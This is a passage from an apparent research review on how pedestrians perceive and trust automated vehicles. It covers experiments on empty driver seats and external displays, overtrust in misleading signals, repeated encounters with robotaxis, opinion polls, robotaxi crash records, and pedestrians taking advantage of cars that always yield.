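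Of the three explanations, the dominance of the car's movement best accounts for how pedestrians behave. Outside the laboratory, the other two are also needed, because some people cross calmly only because they have not noticed that the driver seat is empty. The most likely explanation for pedestrians' feelings is that an empty seat makes young adults uneasy when they attend to it, and that a car visibly slowing down draws their attention away from it.

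### Empty cars, passengers and safety operators

A car with an empty driver seat may be otherwise empty, carry riders in the back, or have a safety operator in the front passenger seat. None of the experiments compared these cases. The blue car in virtual reality was empty, the Stanford car appeared to be empty, and the Nottingham car had its visible "passenger". Rothenbücher and colleagues noted that people might view a car with someone aboard differently, and left the question for later work.

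Comparing the Stanford and Nottingham studies does not show whether an empty driver seat makes pedestrians feel less safe. At Stanford, 87% of those interviewed thought the car was driving itself, against 52% in the Nottingham survey. The visible passenger in the Nottingham car might have lowered belief, because a figure inside makes a car look like any other. But the Stanford car also had fake sensors and large stickers, while the Nottingham car had only its displays to suggest automation. One Nottingham respondent cited the passenger as a reason to believe the car was driving itself, saying "There was no driver, just a passenger in the back passenger seat". The rates of avoidance also differ, at 2 in 67 for Stanford and 4 in 520 for Nottingham, but the two people at Stanford were reacting to a car that lurched.

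Riders in the back could plausibly reassure pedestrians, since they have trusted the car with their own safety, but they could just as plausibly make the empty front seat more conspicuous. A safety operator in the passenger seat looks much like a driver from the kerb, and pedestrians who make that mistake will treat the car as an ordinary one. If the operator is looking down at a screen, these pedestrians may even feel less safe than they would in front of an empty car, as the ratings for the man on his phone suggest. In the online videos by Colley and colleagues, however, which front seat the occupant sat in hardly affected whether people would cross.

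An operator in the passenger seat may be able to stop the car, but pedestrians can't see from the kerb whether that seat has any controls.

Researchers can now study this with real driverless cars instead of disguising a driver. By Hubbard's count, Waymo's cars in California drive almost half their miles without a rider, so cars of the same model, with the same software, pass the same crossings both empty and occupied. A camera at a busy crossing could record both. Avoidance is too rare to be a good measure. If about 1% of pedestrians walk around an occupied car, detecting a rate of 2% for an empty one would take about 2,300 people in each group. Crossing time is more practical. Its standard deviation was 1.9 seconds in Nottingham when the car had no display, so about 230 people in each group would be enough to detect a half-second difference.

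Researchers would have to compare cars with and without riders at the same times and places, because robotaxis run empty between rides at particular hours and on particular streets. They would also have to check that the cars approach the crossing at the same speed in both cases, and ask some of the pedestrians after they cross whether they saw anybody in the car.

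## Whether signals on the vehicle can replace the driver

Some designers want external displays to replace the nods and waves that pedestrians lose when the driver's seat is empty. To find out whether a display restores the trust and perceived safety lost without a driver, researchers have to compare three cars: one with an attentive driver, one with no driver, and one with a display but no driver. Most studies leave out the car with a driver, so they can show that people prefer a driverless car with a display to one without, but not how much of the lost trust and perceived safety the display restores.

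### What a display can show

Designers have mainly tried four messages.

| Message | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "I am driving myself" | A light strip with only its middle lit | Whether the car will stop |
| "I have seen you" | A pair of open eyes | What the car will do next |
| "I am stopping" | The word "stopping" | Whom the car is stopping for |
| "You may cross" | A green walking figure | Whether the rest of the road is clear |

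Marker lamps can tell pedestrians that a vehicle is driving itself. A display of eyes, meant to show that the vehicle has seen them, seems closest to eye contact with a driver. But when Wang, Motamedi and colleagues (2019) compared eyes with text and crossing symbols in *Safety Implications of Automated Vehicles Providing External Communication to Pedestrians*, participants rated the eyes lowest on every question. One commented, "You see me, so what?"

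"You may cross" is the most direct answer to the pedestrian's question, but it is also the riskiest message because the automated car controls only itself, not the other traffic the pedestrian has to get past. If the car stops in the near lane and shows a walking figure, the pedestrian may step out into the path of a human driver in the far lane. Some people did this on Dommes and colleagues' simulated street even without a display. Bonneviot and colleagues' survey included a similar case, in which a second car overtakes the one that has stopped.

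Habibovic, Malmsten Lundgren and colleagues (2018), in *Communicating Intent of Automated Vehicles to Pedestrians*, made it a rule that a display should show what the car is about to do and let the pedestrian decide whether to cross. Liu and Hirayama (2023), in *Pre-instruction for Pedestrians Interacting Autonomous Vehicles with eHMI*, add that a carmaker whose car shows "you go first" might be legally liable for what happens next. Some carmakers have been less cautious. Nissan showed a concept car with "after you" on the windscreen, and Mercedes-Benz showed one that projected a zebra crossing onto the road.

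A display that stays off is also ambiguous. *Should automated vehicles communicate their state or intent?* points out that researchers have rarely studied what pedestrians infer from one. Pedestrians used to cars that light up before yielding may assume that a car with a dark display won't yield.

### Two car parks

Two hidden-driver studies, both in car parks, compared all three cars. Habibovic and colleagues used a Volvo in a Gothenburg garage. Its real driver sat on the right, behind a concealed steering wheel, while another person sat at a dummy wheel on the left. This person sought eye contact with the pedestrian when the car was supposedly in manual mode and read a newspaper when it was supposedly driving itself.

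The display was a metre-long strip of lights above the windscreen. Its middle was lit while the car "drove itself", the light spread to the sides when the car was about to yield, and shrank back before the car moved off. The 24 participants crossed to a parking meter and back while the car approached at about 12 km/h and stopped, stood still, or drove past. After each encounter they rated how safe they had felt, from 1 (unsafe) to 5 (safe).

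| Median rating | Attentive "driver" | Newspaper, no display | Newspaper, display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car approached and stopped | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Car was standing still | 5 | 4 | 5 |

With the display, ratings returned to the level seen with an attentive driver. When the car had driven past before the pedestrian reached the roadway, neither the newspaper nor the display made a significant difference. Some participants compared the moving light to eye contact, or took it as a sign that the car had noticed them.

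The display here made up for an inattentive person, though, not an empty seat. In the Leeds virtual reality experiment, people rated a driver on his phone about a point lower for safety than an empty seat, so a drop from 5 to 3 probably overstates what a robotaxi has to make up for. Since 5 was also the top of the scale, equal medians could hide a remaining difference. The participants had also met the car nine times before the ratings counted, and the researchers had explained the lights, because few participants had worked out the meaning for themselves. In an earlier test at an imaginary zebra crossing, eight of nine people noticed the strip on first sight, but none of them understood what it was for.

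Liu and Hirayama used a seat that really did look empty. Their 32 participants, aged 23 to 68, crossed a lane in an underground car park in Japan in front of a Toyota Prius that never exceeded 8 km/h. Mirror film hid the driver on the left, and a dummy wheel on the right made the car look like an ordinary Japanese one. Each person met the car five times in each of four conditions, always in this order:

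1. A man at the dummy wheel stopped and gestured "after you".
2. The seat was empty and the car had no display.
3. The seat was empty, and a panel lit up after the car had stopped with a Japanese phrase meaning "not moving". It blinked twice before the car left.
4. The car was the same, but the researchers had first explained and demonstrated the panel.

The table shows, in standard deviations, how much worse each driverless version did than the car with the man in it. A negative number means the driverless version did better.

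| Rating | No display | Display, unexplained | Display, explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 1.02 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Relief while crossing | 0.97 | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Understanding what the car intended | 0.79 | 0.16 | −0.24 |
| Sense of danger | 0.53 | 0.10 | −0.13 |
| Hesitation | 0.65 | 0.03 | −0.12 |

Without a display, the empty car was rated significantly worse than a car with a driver on every measure. A display that was not explained closed more than half of the gap in trust. With an explained display, the empty car was not significantly worse on any measure.

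Trust in the car did not differ significantly before and after people were taught what the display meant (p = 0.13), so the direct comparison does not show that they trusted the display only after the lesson. The lesson did make them significantly surer of what the car would do and more relieved. It was probably needed because of the display's wording. Liu and Hirayama chose "not moving" partly because it is vague, and a pedestrian might take it to mean that the car had broken down.

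The fixed order is a bigger problem, because by the time people saw the explained display, they had watched the empty car stop and wait ten times, and that alone could have restored much of their trust. Practice is a poor explanation for the initial drop, since people usually grow more comfortable with repetition, and here they grew less comfortable. But the drop also reflects the loss of a friendly gesture at walking pace, so it is weak evidence about faster roads.

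### Better ratings, unchanged decisions

Participants' feelings and behaviour clearly differed in a University of California test by Wang and colleagues. A driver disguised as a car seat drove towards ten young adults at up to 24 km/h in a car with a roof panel more than a metre wide. The panel showed text, crossing symbols, animated eyes or nothing. Participants also met an ordinary car with a visible driver. They pressed a key to show when they would cross.

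Average decision times ranged from 9.06 seconds for the ordinary car to 11.16 seconds for the animated eyes, but the differences were not significant. The eyes may still have slowed people down, because a test with ten people can easily miss a two-second difference, and a pilot with six people had produced nearly the same times (9.16 and 11.12 seconds).

The timing suggests why the panel mattered so little. It changed to its "stopping" message when the car was about 47 metres away, but the car didn't begin to brake until it was about 22 metres away. By a rough calculation, participants could read the message two and a half seconds after they first looked, saw the car start to slow after about six seconds, and saw it stop after about twelve. On average they decided after nine seconds or more, so they waited until the braking confirmed the message.

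The researchers conclude that the text and the symbols helped people feel safe and trust the car. Participants rated the text well, giving it 5.4 out of 7 for safety and 5.3 for trust. But these ratings compare the displays only with one another, not with the blank panel or the ordinary car, so they show which display people liked best but not whether any display restored trust.

Other experiments on decisions disagree. According to Wang and colleagues, Clamann, Aubert and Cummings found no difference between a van with a walk symbol, one that showed its speed and one with a blank screen, and only 12% of participants said that a display had influenced them. Chang and colleagues found that eyes on the headlights cut decision time in virtual reality from 2.32 to 2.03 seconds, and in the video experiment with 61 young adults a pedestrian icon cut it by about a second. De Clercq and colleagues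 found that people felt safe to cross earlier when the display came on earlier. Displays can evidently speed up pedestrians' decisions if they come on early enough and people believe them, but that belief also makes a wrong display dangerous.

The results agree much better on pedestrians' feelings. In *Enhancing Autonomous Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction in Shared Spaces*, Yue, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested a display that projects the vehicle's path for the next three seconds onto the ground and redraws it as the pedestrian moves. The virtual vehicles were small and drove at 10 km/h, so the projected path was up to 8 metres long. The 18 participants, nearly all of them young women, felt safer and reported more trust among several vehicles with projections than among several without. The average gain on both measures was about as large as the standard deviation of individual gains, which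 is a big effect.

The study has no vehicle with a driver, so it can't show whether the projections raised trust to the level people have in a human driver. It does show a problem with several vehicles projecting at once, which tests with a single car miss. Seven people had trouble telling which vehicles were slowing or stopping, and nine trusted the vehicles less when their movements changed. Eight felt that the projected paths intruded on pedestrians' space.

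Colley, Kopp and colleagues (2026), in *eHMI for All*, also found that displays raised trust and perceived safety in virtual reality, for cyclists and drivers as well as pedestrians. One display in the online survey by Bonneviot and colleagues showed a chauffeur avatar on the windscreen, who smiled, saluted and opened his arms when it was safe to cross. Respondents trusted the avatar more than bands of coloured lights, and they trusted a system of roadside posts with signals and detectors, which could stop the cars, more than either. However, they had only watched narrated films of each system and did not have to step into a road.

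### When the display is wrong

A display that raises trust is useful only if the trust is deserved. In *Overtrust in External Cues of Automated Vehicles* (Holländer, Wintersberger and Butz, 2019), 18 people each crossed a virtual street twelve times in front of a car. The car showed either a green figure and stopped, or a yellow hand and drove on. For half of them, the display was wrong once, in the ninth trial.

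People trusted the display very highly before they had any experience with it. Trust and perceived safety fell sharply after a wrong signal, but both recovered within the three remaining trials. This recovery may not be a good thing, because someone who has seen one wrong signal in twelve has reason to think the display fails about 8% of the time, which is far too often to rely on it when stepping in front of a car.

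The experiment could provide little evidence about the danger itself. The error alternated between a yellow hand on a car that stopped and a green figure on a car that did not, so only four or five people encountered the second, dangerous kind, and the car never hit anybody.

Kaleefathullah, Merat and colleagues (2020), in *External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading*, exposed every participant to the dangerous error. In Leeds, 60 people aged 18 to 35 crossed a projected one-lane street in front of a car that came round a corner at 48 km/h. A pulsing white band of light on the car meant that it was yielding. The band came on one second before the car began to brake for half of the participants, and one second after for the others. The light came on in 18 of the 36 trials, and the car stopped every time. When the light stayed off, the car stopped in a third of the trials.

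In the 37th trial, the light came on when the car was 38 metres away, but the car kept going. Thirty-five percent of participants walked onto the road, which participants almost never did in ordinary trials when the car did not stop. At 48 km/h, the car needed 2.8 seconds to reach them, and crossing the 4.2-metre lane at a brisk pace takes 2.7 seconds. At that pace, a participant would have cleared the car only by setting off the instant the light appeared, and then by a fraction of a second.

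The timing of the light made no significant difference to how many people stepped out. This is surprising because some people had always seen the light come on after braking began, so for them a light on a car at full speed was a sign that something was wrong. The result suggests that they watched the light without checking it against the car's speed, although with about 30 people per group the study could have missed a moderate difference.

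These participants had reason to trust the light, because the researchers had told them what it meant and it had been right 18 times out of 18. But a run like that can't rule out a display that is wrong 15% of the time. The 35% is probably too high for a real street, since a virtual car can't hurt anyone. The researchers left seven participants out of the main analysis because they so often walked in front of cars that were not stopping. Even a much smaller share would matter, though. If a display came on wrongly in one encounter in 10,000 and 5% of pedestrians followed it, five people in every million encounters would step out in front of a car that was not going to stop.

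Such an error can happen without a fault. Kaleefathullah and colleagues note that a pedestrian would see much the same thing if the car signalled that it was yielding to someone further down the road.

### Whether automated vehicles need displays

de Winter and Dodou (2022), in *External human–machine interfaces*, review the arguments on both sides of this dispute. Supporters hold that displays are vital because they fill the social void that the driver leaves. The two car-park studies are the best evidence for this, since in both of them people felt clearly worse without an attentive driver and about as good as before once they understood the display. Habibovic and colleagues add that motion can mislead, as when a car slows only to turn.

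Sceptics can answer that on most roads a display has little to replace, since few drivers gesture and an empty driver's seat has hardly changed crossing decisions in experiments. On this view, a display improves a feeling that had little effect on behaviour, and adds a new source of error. Pedestrians would also have to learn what the signals mean. Liu and Hirayama suggest teaching them through television commercials, which would work much better if all carmakers used the same signals. An intermediate view, which Bonneviot and colleagues attribute to Schieben and colleagues, is that displays are useful only where there are no traffic lights or marked crossings.

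The value of signals on the vehicle depends largely on how much trust pedestrians lose when there is no driver, and the newest evidence suggests they lose little. In July and August 2026, researchers from universities in Chemnitz and Berlin had pedestrians rate encounters with a shuttle that was supposedly driving itself, under manual control or under remote control. According to idw's *How Should Automated Vehicles Interact with Pedestrians?* (2026), a report from a German science news service, the mode had no significant influence on how people experienced the encounter. They generally found it safe and comfortable, though slightly less so at higher speeds. These are only first results, but if people feel much the same about a shuttle in any mode, a display has little trust to restore.

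The trials did not test displays. A second study varied how the shuttle braked and where it stopped, and both substantially influenced how pedestrians perceived the encounter. Gentle braking that ends well short of the crossing may therefore tell pedestrians much of what a display would, without requiring them to learn a signal or risking that a faulty one misleads them.

A display is most useful once the car has stopped and its motion gives no more clues, and a mistake then would probably do less harm. A car that pulls off gently by mistake from 4 metres away reaches the pedestrian at about 10 km/h, whereas the car in the Leeds experiment arrived at 48 km/h. The Japanese panel, which lit up only after the car had stopped, restored most of the lost trust without requiring anyone to step out in front of a moving car.

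## How trust changes as pedestrians meet automated vehicles on the road

A pedestrian in Phoenix may walk past several robotaxis a day, so whatever puzzles her in the first week should be familiar by the tenth week. But Yang (2024), in *Automated Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction*, a doctoral thesis from Leeds, points out that most studies record only how pedestrians respond at first.

### Twenty minutes among robotaxis

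Chang, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *The Formation of Trust in Autonomous Vehicles after Interacting with Robotaxis*, measured trust before and after real encounters. For 20 minutes, 33 participants crossed a road in Guangzhou as often as they could, judging for themselves when it was safe. They used a zebra crossing without traffic lights, on a 15-metre-wide road where robotaxis carry paying passengers. The traffic included buses, trucks, ordinary cars and robotaxis, as well as a level 4 car that Pony.ai supplied to drive through the crossing repeatedly. A light on the roof of each automated vehicle showed that the system was driving.

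Thirty-one of the participants were between 18 and 34. Participants filled in a six-point trust questionnaire before and after the session, and Deb's receptivity questionnaire only afterwards.

The paper concludes that trust rose significantly. The table lists the terms in the paper's final statistical model, which predicts trust scores. The comfort score comes from the "interaction" part of the receptivity questionnaire, which mostly covers how people would feel about crossing in front of fully automated vehicles.

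| Term | Coefficient | Standard error | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing (before or after the crossings) | −0.56 | 0.43 | 0.2 |
| Comfort score | 0.69 | 0.09 | below 0.001 |
| Comfort score combined with timing | −0.31 | 0.34 | 0.01 |
| Errors as a pedestrian | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Lack of considerate behaviour | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Timing alone made no significant difference, so the evidence for a change in trust comes from the term that combines timing with comfort score. The p-value of 0.2 for timing doesn't rule out an average rise. In a model with a combined term, the timing coefficient normally describes somebody with a comfort score of zero, which is below the scale's minimum of 1. Mean trust before and after the session would show whether trust rose on average, but the paper doesn't report it in the text or the table.

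The combined term has a more serious problem, because a coefficient smaller than its standard error can't be significant at p = 0.01. According to the text, each extra point of comfort went with 0.69 more points of trust before the crossings and 0.82 more afterwards. That is a difference of 0.13, not 0.31. If 0.13 is right, the change in trust for a person with comfort score $c$ is one of these two, depending on which questionnaire the timing coefficient refers to:

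$$-0.56 + 0.13\,c \quad\text{or}\quad 0.56 + 0.13\,c$$

Under the first formula, trust rose only in people with a comfort score above about 4.3 out of 7 and fell in everyone else. Under the second, trust rose in everyone by 0.7 to 1.5 points, a large increase for 20 minutes. Each formula conflicts with another number in the table, so the published figures don't show which is correct.

Even the link between trust and comfort may reflect how they were measured. Participants answered the comfort questions in the same sitting as the second trust questionnaire, and the two overlap in content. Answers given minutes apart also tend to agree more closely than answers given before and after a 20-minute session. The link could therefore have grown stronger even if comfortable people gained no more trust than anyone else.

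Careless and inconsiderate pedestrians trusted the cars more overall, both before and after the session, as the last two rows of the table show. Chang and colleagues also suggest that careless pedestrians gained more trust because the cars responded safely to their mistakes. This is plausible, but the model doesn't support it, since the researchers dropped the terms that would have shown a larger rise among these people because those terms weren't significant.

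Any rise in trust could have other explanations too. No comparison group spent 20 minutes crossing among only ordinary cars, so participants may have simply got used to the crossing or guessed what the researchers hoped to find. They all lived near a zone where robotaxis operate, so many had probably seen one before, although the paper treats them as newcomers. The researchers told them that the Pony.ai car was "fully unmanned", although a safety operator sat in its front seat. He never intervened, but anyone who noticed him may have trusted the car because of him.

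The automated cars all drove cautiously, so participants saw nothing that should have lowered their trust. The session can show at most that good behaviour builds trust. Trust is calibrated when it matches how safely the cars behave, and testing for that would also require seeing how people react when a car does something wrong. Chang and colleagues left failures and near-crashes to future research.

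### What other repeated encounters teach

*How Do Pedestrians' Perception Change toward Autonomous Vehicles* (Zou, Ogle and colleagues, 2024) found a clearer rise in a virtual-reality experiment. Fifty people each completed 27 trials, crossing virtual multilane roads away from any crosswalk. On a five-point scale, their average ratings rose from 2.92 to 3.80 for attitude to automated vehicles and from 3.09 to 3.64 for belief that the vehicles detect and deal with pedestrians effectively. This study had no comparison group either.

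Although the average does not show it, 15 of the 50 people lowered their rating on one of the four questions about effectiveness, and six became less convinced that the vehicles would make roads safer.

It is also a little worrying that participants in that experiment learned that, to cross in front of some cars, they had to step out first and rely on the car to stop. Cars with a blue signal never yielded, while cars with a yellow signal "negotiated", giving way only if the pedestrian stepped into their path. The attitudes of people who trusted the yellow signal most also improved most, though they rated the signal only after the session, when a good experience would have raised both scores.

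Considerate pedestrians gained more trust than others in this experiment, but in Guangzhou they trusted the cars less. Both findings can be true, because Zou and colleagues measured how much attitudes changed, while the Guangzhou result describes the overall level of trust. Zou and colleagues think people who follow rules understood the signals better and so came to trust them.

Street interviews also link trust to familiarity. Zou and colleagues describe a field study in which Reig and others interviewed 32 American pedestrians who had encountered real automated vehicles. Those who knew less about the vehicles trusted them less. The interviews can't show whether the knowledge or the trust came first, since people who like the technology probably also read more about it.

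Parkin, Crawford and colleagues (2023), in *Cyclist and pedestrian trust in automated vehicles*, compared trust across manoeuvres rather than over time. Their 134 participants, aged 18 to 79, saw an automated vehicle turn into a side road, overtake a parked car and drive over a zebra crossing, sometimes giving way to a cyclist or pedestrian. Trust was higher after manoeuvres in which the vehicle had to give way to a cyclist, which the researchers attribute to the reassurance of seeing it do so. Trust didn't differ significantly by age or between people who mainly walked, cycled or drove.

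This suggests that bystanders can gain trust by watching a car yield to somebody else, which must happen far more often on a busy street than having a car yield to them. Parkin and colleagues also found some differences between the road trial and a simulator, especially for complex manoeuvres, and advise against relying on simulators alone. But pedestrians watched the road trial from the pavement and sat inside the vehicle in the simulator, so the comparison changes their point of view as well as the technology.

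In Leeds, Yang tracked pedestrians' crossing decisions and head and eye movements over repeated encounters on a projected virtual street. In one experiment she linked the street to a driving simulator so that a pedestrian and a human driver could meet there. A vehicle's braking and sideways movement influenced crossing more than a zebra crossing did. With repetition, people changed their crossing decisions and how they looked at the traffic. They also turned their heads less when an automated vehicle had an external display.

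Yang takes the reduced head-turning as a sign that the display made the vehicle's intention easier to understand, though it may also mean that people check the car itself less. We can't infer from her results how much the pedestrians trusted the cars, because crossing and looking can change with practice whether or not trust does.

### Riding in one and walking near one

Most polls ask whether people would ride in a driverless car. YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026), a poll of 1,112 American adults in May, also asked whether they would feel safe crossing in front of one. The table shows how many would feel very or somewhat safe as a passenger and as a pedestrian.

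| Role | With driverless cars | Without driverless cars | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger in the car | 29% | 81% | 52 points |
| Driver in a city | 31% | 69% | 38 points |
| Pedestrian in a city | 27% | 65% | 38 points |

Pedestrians and passengers feel about equally unsafe around driverless cars. Because people already feel less safe on foot than in a conventional car, driverless cars reduce pedestrians' sense of safety less than passengers'.

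YouGov also asked which car would be safer to encounter at a crosswalk. Sixty-one per cent chose a car driven by an average person and 11% a driverless one, while the rest saw no difference or weren't sure. For riding, 65% chose the human-driven car and 7% the driverless one. By contrast, British respondents surveyed by Hulse and colleagues in 2016 rated their risk of an accident as pedestrians slightly lower with automated cars. Pedestrians' preference for automated cars therefore doesn't hold across surveys, but these two polls asked different questions in different countries, so they can't show that opinion has fallen.

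Few of the Americans surveyed could have answered from experience, since only 19% said driverless taxis operated in their city or town and 4% had ridden in a driverless car. In the West, where Waymo has driven most of its miles, 22% were "very worried", compared with 44% in the Northeast. This is consistent with familiarity reducing worry, though the regions differ in many other ways.

Los Angeles is a better place to study the effect of familiarity, because robotaxis have become common there. Researchers at the University of Southern California surveyed 1,280 county residents between February and May 2026, according to MyNewsLA's *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026). Only 5% had used a driverless ride service in the past year, and 9% considered such vehicles safe from crashes, the lowest rating of any means of transport in the survey. However, 23% considered them safe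 from harassment or crime, compared with 17% for rides with a driver.

The Los Angeles results show that people can trust a car in one respect and distrust it in another, but they concern riding in vehicles rather than meeting them on foot. The researchers say it is unclear whether respondents distrust the technology or fear how other drivers will react to it. Other drivers can endanger a robotaxi's passengers, whereas a pedestrian in front of it mainly needs it to stop, so low trust scores for riding may overstate pedestrians' distrust.

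People feel worse about automated cars in Britain, where they have had little chance to meet them. YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars* found Britons the most wary, with 73% uneasy about driverless cars. Jervis (2026), in *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars*, also reports that Britons are the most uncomfortable about riding in one. They also fear job losses most, but that does not show that they expect the cars to hit them.

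Companies are testing robotaxis in London with safety personnel aboard. The Greater London Authority's *Autonomous Vehicles Polling* (2026), a poll of 1,053 residents, found that 29% supported robotaxis in the city and 42% opposed them. Asked to pick up to three concerns, 48% chose the vehicles' ability to respond to unexpected situations, 41% chose road danger, and 28% chose the absence of a human driver. The question didn't separate danger to passengers from danger to pedestrians. YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving cars?* found that most residents were uncomfortable with the vehicles, although they tended to believe that self-driving cars will one day be as safe as human-driven ones.

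### How often robotaxis injure pedestrians

Waymo publishes the most detailed crash record. Its staff compare the number of crashes involving its driverless cars, regardless of fault, with the number they would expect if human drivers had driven the same distance in the same areas.

In December 2025, Waymo reported that its robotaxis had 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than its human benchmark, or 87 fewer. These figures imply six or seven such crashes for the robotaxis and about 94 for human drivers. With so few crashes, the robotaxis' true rate could be about twice the observed one, which would still be some 85% below the human benchmark. An earlier Waymo analysis of 56.7 million miles, accepted by the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*, found a 92% reduction.

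CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025) reports that the December 2025 update covers data through the end of September 2025. If the pedestrian figures cover the same 127 million miles, Waymo's robotaxis injured a pedestrian about once every 20 million miles, and human drivers would have done so about once every 1.4 million miles.

Waymo's newest figures cover more than 270 million miles in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco through the end of June 2026. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes of all kinds (841 fewer) and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. These totals include people in cars, so the December figure is more useful for a pedestrian.

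On this record, the 61% of Americans who think an average driver is safer at a crosswalk than a driverless car trust Waymo's cars too little. Their distrust is partly excusable because YouGov asked about driverless cars in general. Waymo's record in five areas doesn't show how safe another company's software is, or a Tesla whose driver is supposed to be watching, so a pedestrian has no good reason to assume that an unfamiliar robotaxi drives like a Waymo.

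Injuries are too rare for pedestrians to learn the injury rate of robotaxis from their own crossings. Comparing that rate with the rate for human drivers takes records of millions of miles, so well-founded trust in robotaxis has to come partly from published statistics and from trust in whoever compiled them.

News of crashes reaches people more easily than statistics do. The best-known case is the 2018 Uber crash in Arizona, although that car had a safety operator in it. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi also hit her and stopped, but then tried to pull over and dragged her about six metres. California suspended Cruise's permit to run driverless cars that month. Pedestrians' safety depends on what the system does after a collision as well as on whether it brakes.

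*Pedestrians' perceived vulnerability and observed behaviours relating to crossing and passing interactions* (Hulse, 2023) cites research by Tapiro and colleagues for the view that isolated but widely publicised incidents can raise safety concerns in the short term. This is unsurprising, because a robotaxi that injures someone may make national news, while the crashes it avoids that a human driver would have had go unreported. To measure the effect on pedestrians' trust, researchers would need to survey people in the same city before and after a crash, and compare them with people in a city where robotaxis had not crashed.

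### Stepping out because the car will stop

Too much trust could be more dangerous than the current distrust. Adam Millard-Ball argued in 2018 that automated vehicles will be so cautious and law-abiding that pedestrians will feel less vulnerable near them and take more risks. If everyone knows that a car always stops, people can walk out whenever they like and the car may make little progress. Roboticists call a machine that people can block this way a freezing robot.

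Şahin, Hemesath and Boll (2022), in *Deviant Behavior of Pedestrians*, set out the argument as a game. Crossing at once is worth 1 to the pedestrian, waiting costs 1, and being hit costs 1,000. If $p$ is the probability that the car yields, she should walk if

$$p - 1000\,(1-p) > -1, \quad\text{that is,}\quad p > \frac{999}{1001} \approx 0.998$$

Human drivers don't yield very reliably to people who step out without warning, so the pedestrian waits. If the car is certain to yield, she gains two units by walking and has no reason to wait.

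Şahin and colleagues object that this calculation leaves out punishment by other people. A pedestrian who jaywalks may get a fine or a nasty look, so she should also subtract the penalty multiplied by the chance of receiving it. With a car that always stops, a fine worth 20 units would cancel the two-unit gain from jaywalking if the police caught one jaywalker in ten.

#### Pods in Greenwich

Hulse tested Millard-Ball's prediction during a 2018 trial in London, using a survey and observation. Before the trial, 267 people who lived or worked in the borough of Greenwich rated the risk to pedestrians as about the same among automated vehicles as among ordinary ones (p = 0.54). They expected passengers to be in more danger in automated vehicles. The pedestrian ratings don't support the first part of Millard-Ball's argument, that people will feel less vulnerable.

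Researchers then discreetly watched people meet four electric pods on a path the pods shared with pedestrians and cyclists. The pods were labelled "driverless" and travelled at about 15 km/h. Each carried a steward who could take over, but reflective windows hid the faces of everyone aboard from passers-by.

Researchers observed 66 pedestrians crossing the path of an approaching pod. Of these, 48% crossed in front of it, 41% went behind it and 11% waited. In earlier studies of ordinary vehicles at unmarked crossing points, 35% to 40% of people waited. About half of those who crossed in front of the pod did so when it was within 10 metres, which Hulse classed as unsafe.

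The pods' low speed probably explains much of this apparent boldness. At 15 km/h, a pod takes 2.4 seconds to cover 10 metres and can stop within about three metres with fairly firm braking. Stepping out 10 metres ahead of a pod is therefore much safer than doing so in front of a car at 50 km/h. Hulse did not compare the pods with an ordinary vehicle on the same path at the same speed, and the earlier studies concerned ordinary roads. By her count, 19% of the people who crossed in front of a pod sped up while crossing, so a few of them may not have assumed it would stop.

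When a pod travelling along the path came towards people, 95% moved aside, and 73% did so when it came from behind. On days without pods, more than half walked in the middle or spread out across the path. Of roughly 230 people approached by a pod, Hulse describes only one as blocking it on purpose. This young man stayed in front of the pod, which had to follow him slowly, and eventually let it through with an angry remark and gesture.

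Hulse concluded that people didn't take undue risks and that Millard-Ball's prediction had not yet come true. She added that this could change as people gain experience, try crossing earlier and come to no harm. The observations ended after five weeks, when the pods were still a novelty, so they are weak evidence about habits that would take longer to form.

#### Pizza, police and jaywalking

Şahin and colleagues told people in advance how the cars would behave, as a substitute for years of experience. Their 36 participants, with a mean age of 25, played a virtual reality game in which they delivered pizza across a street. Two waves of traffic passed about three seconds apart. Participants could hurry through the gap or wait until the road was clear, and in some rounds only those who hurried earned a bonus point.

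The first car after the gap was either automated or driven by a person. Participants knew that automated cars always stopped as soon as someone stepped onto the road. Human drivers might stop if the participant made a hand signal, and did so in half the rounds. Participants crossed either alone or near one of three kinds of bystander: a police officer, a mother waiting with her child, or a person who walked out and stopped the traffic.

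| Condition | Predicted share who crossed without waiting |
|---|---|
| Human-driven car | 26% |
| Automated car | 73% |
| Nobody else there | 38% |
| Police officer there | 16% |
| Mother and child there | 39% |
| No time pressure | 35% |
| Time pressure | 49% |

People were nearly three times as likely to cross in front of the automated car. When another person walked out and stopped the traffic, the crossing rate rose by 33 percentage points, although this partly reflects safety, since the cars had already stopped.

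Şahin and colleagues then repeated the analysis for rounds in which the human driver stopped on request or would have done so. The difference disappeared, with 71% crossing in front of automated cars and 72% in front of human-driven ones. They conclude that people respond to the risk of a crash and not to automation itself. The result points that way, but the comparison is uneven. A crossing in front of a human driver counted only if it came after the initial gap, by which time the driver had usually shown that he would stop. People facing an automated car could cross at once, relying on the promise that it would stop. One participant said he hadn't waited for the car's blue light, which came on when it started to brake.

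The police officer reduced crossing in this second analysis too, from 81% to 36%, even though the officer caught people only half the time. If that carries over to real streets, ordinary enforcement could limit how much pedestrians exploit cautious cars without making the cars less cautious. The mother and child had little effect overall. However, the fine in the game was only a lost delivery, and being hit ended a game instead of causing an injury. Participants also rated the realism of the virtual street below the middle of the scale.

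The researchers told participants that the cars would always yield, so the experiment shows what people do once they believe this, but not how many pedestrians come to believe it on a real street. Other studies suggest that some people will test the cars. Şahin and colleagues cite a hidden-driver study in which road users obstructed an apparently driverless car, some out of playful curiosity and some aggressively. They also describe a virtual-reality study with 180 participants, in which some teenagers stepped back and forth on the road once they noticed that the vehicles reacted to them.

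#### A car that always brakes does not always stop in time

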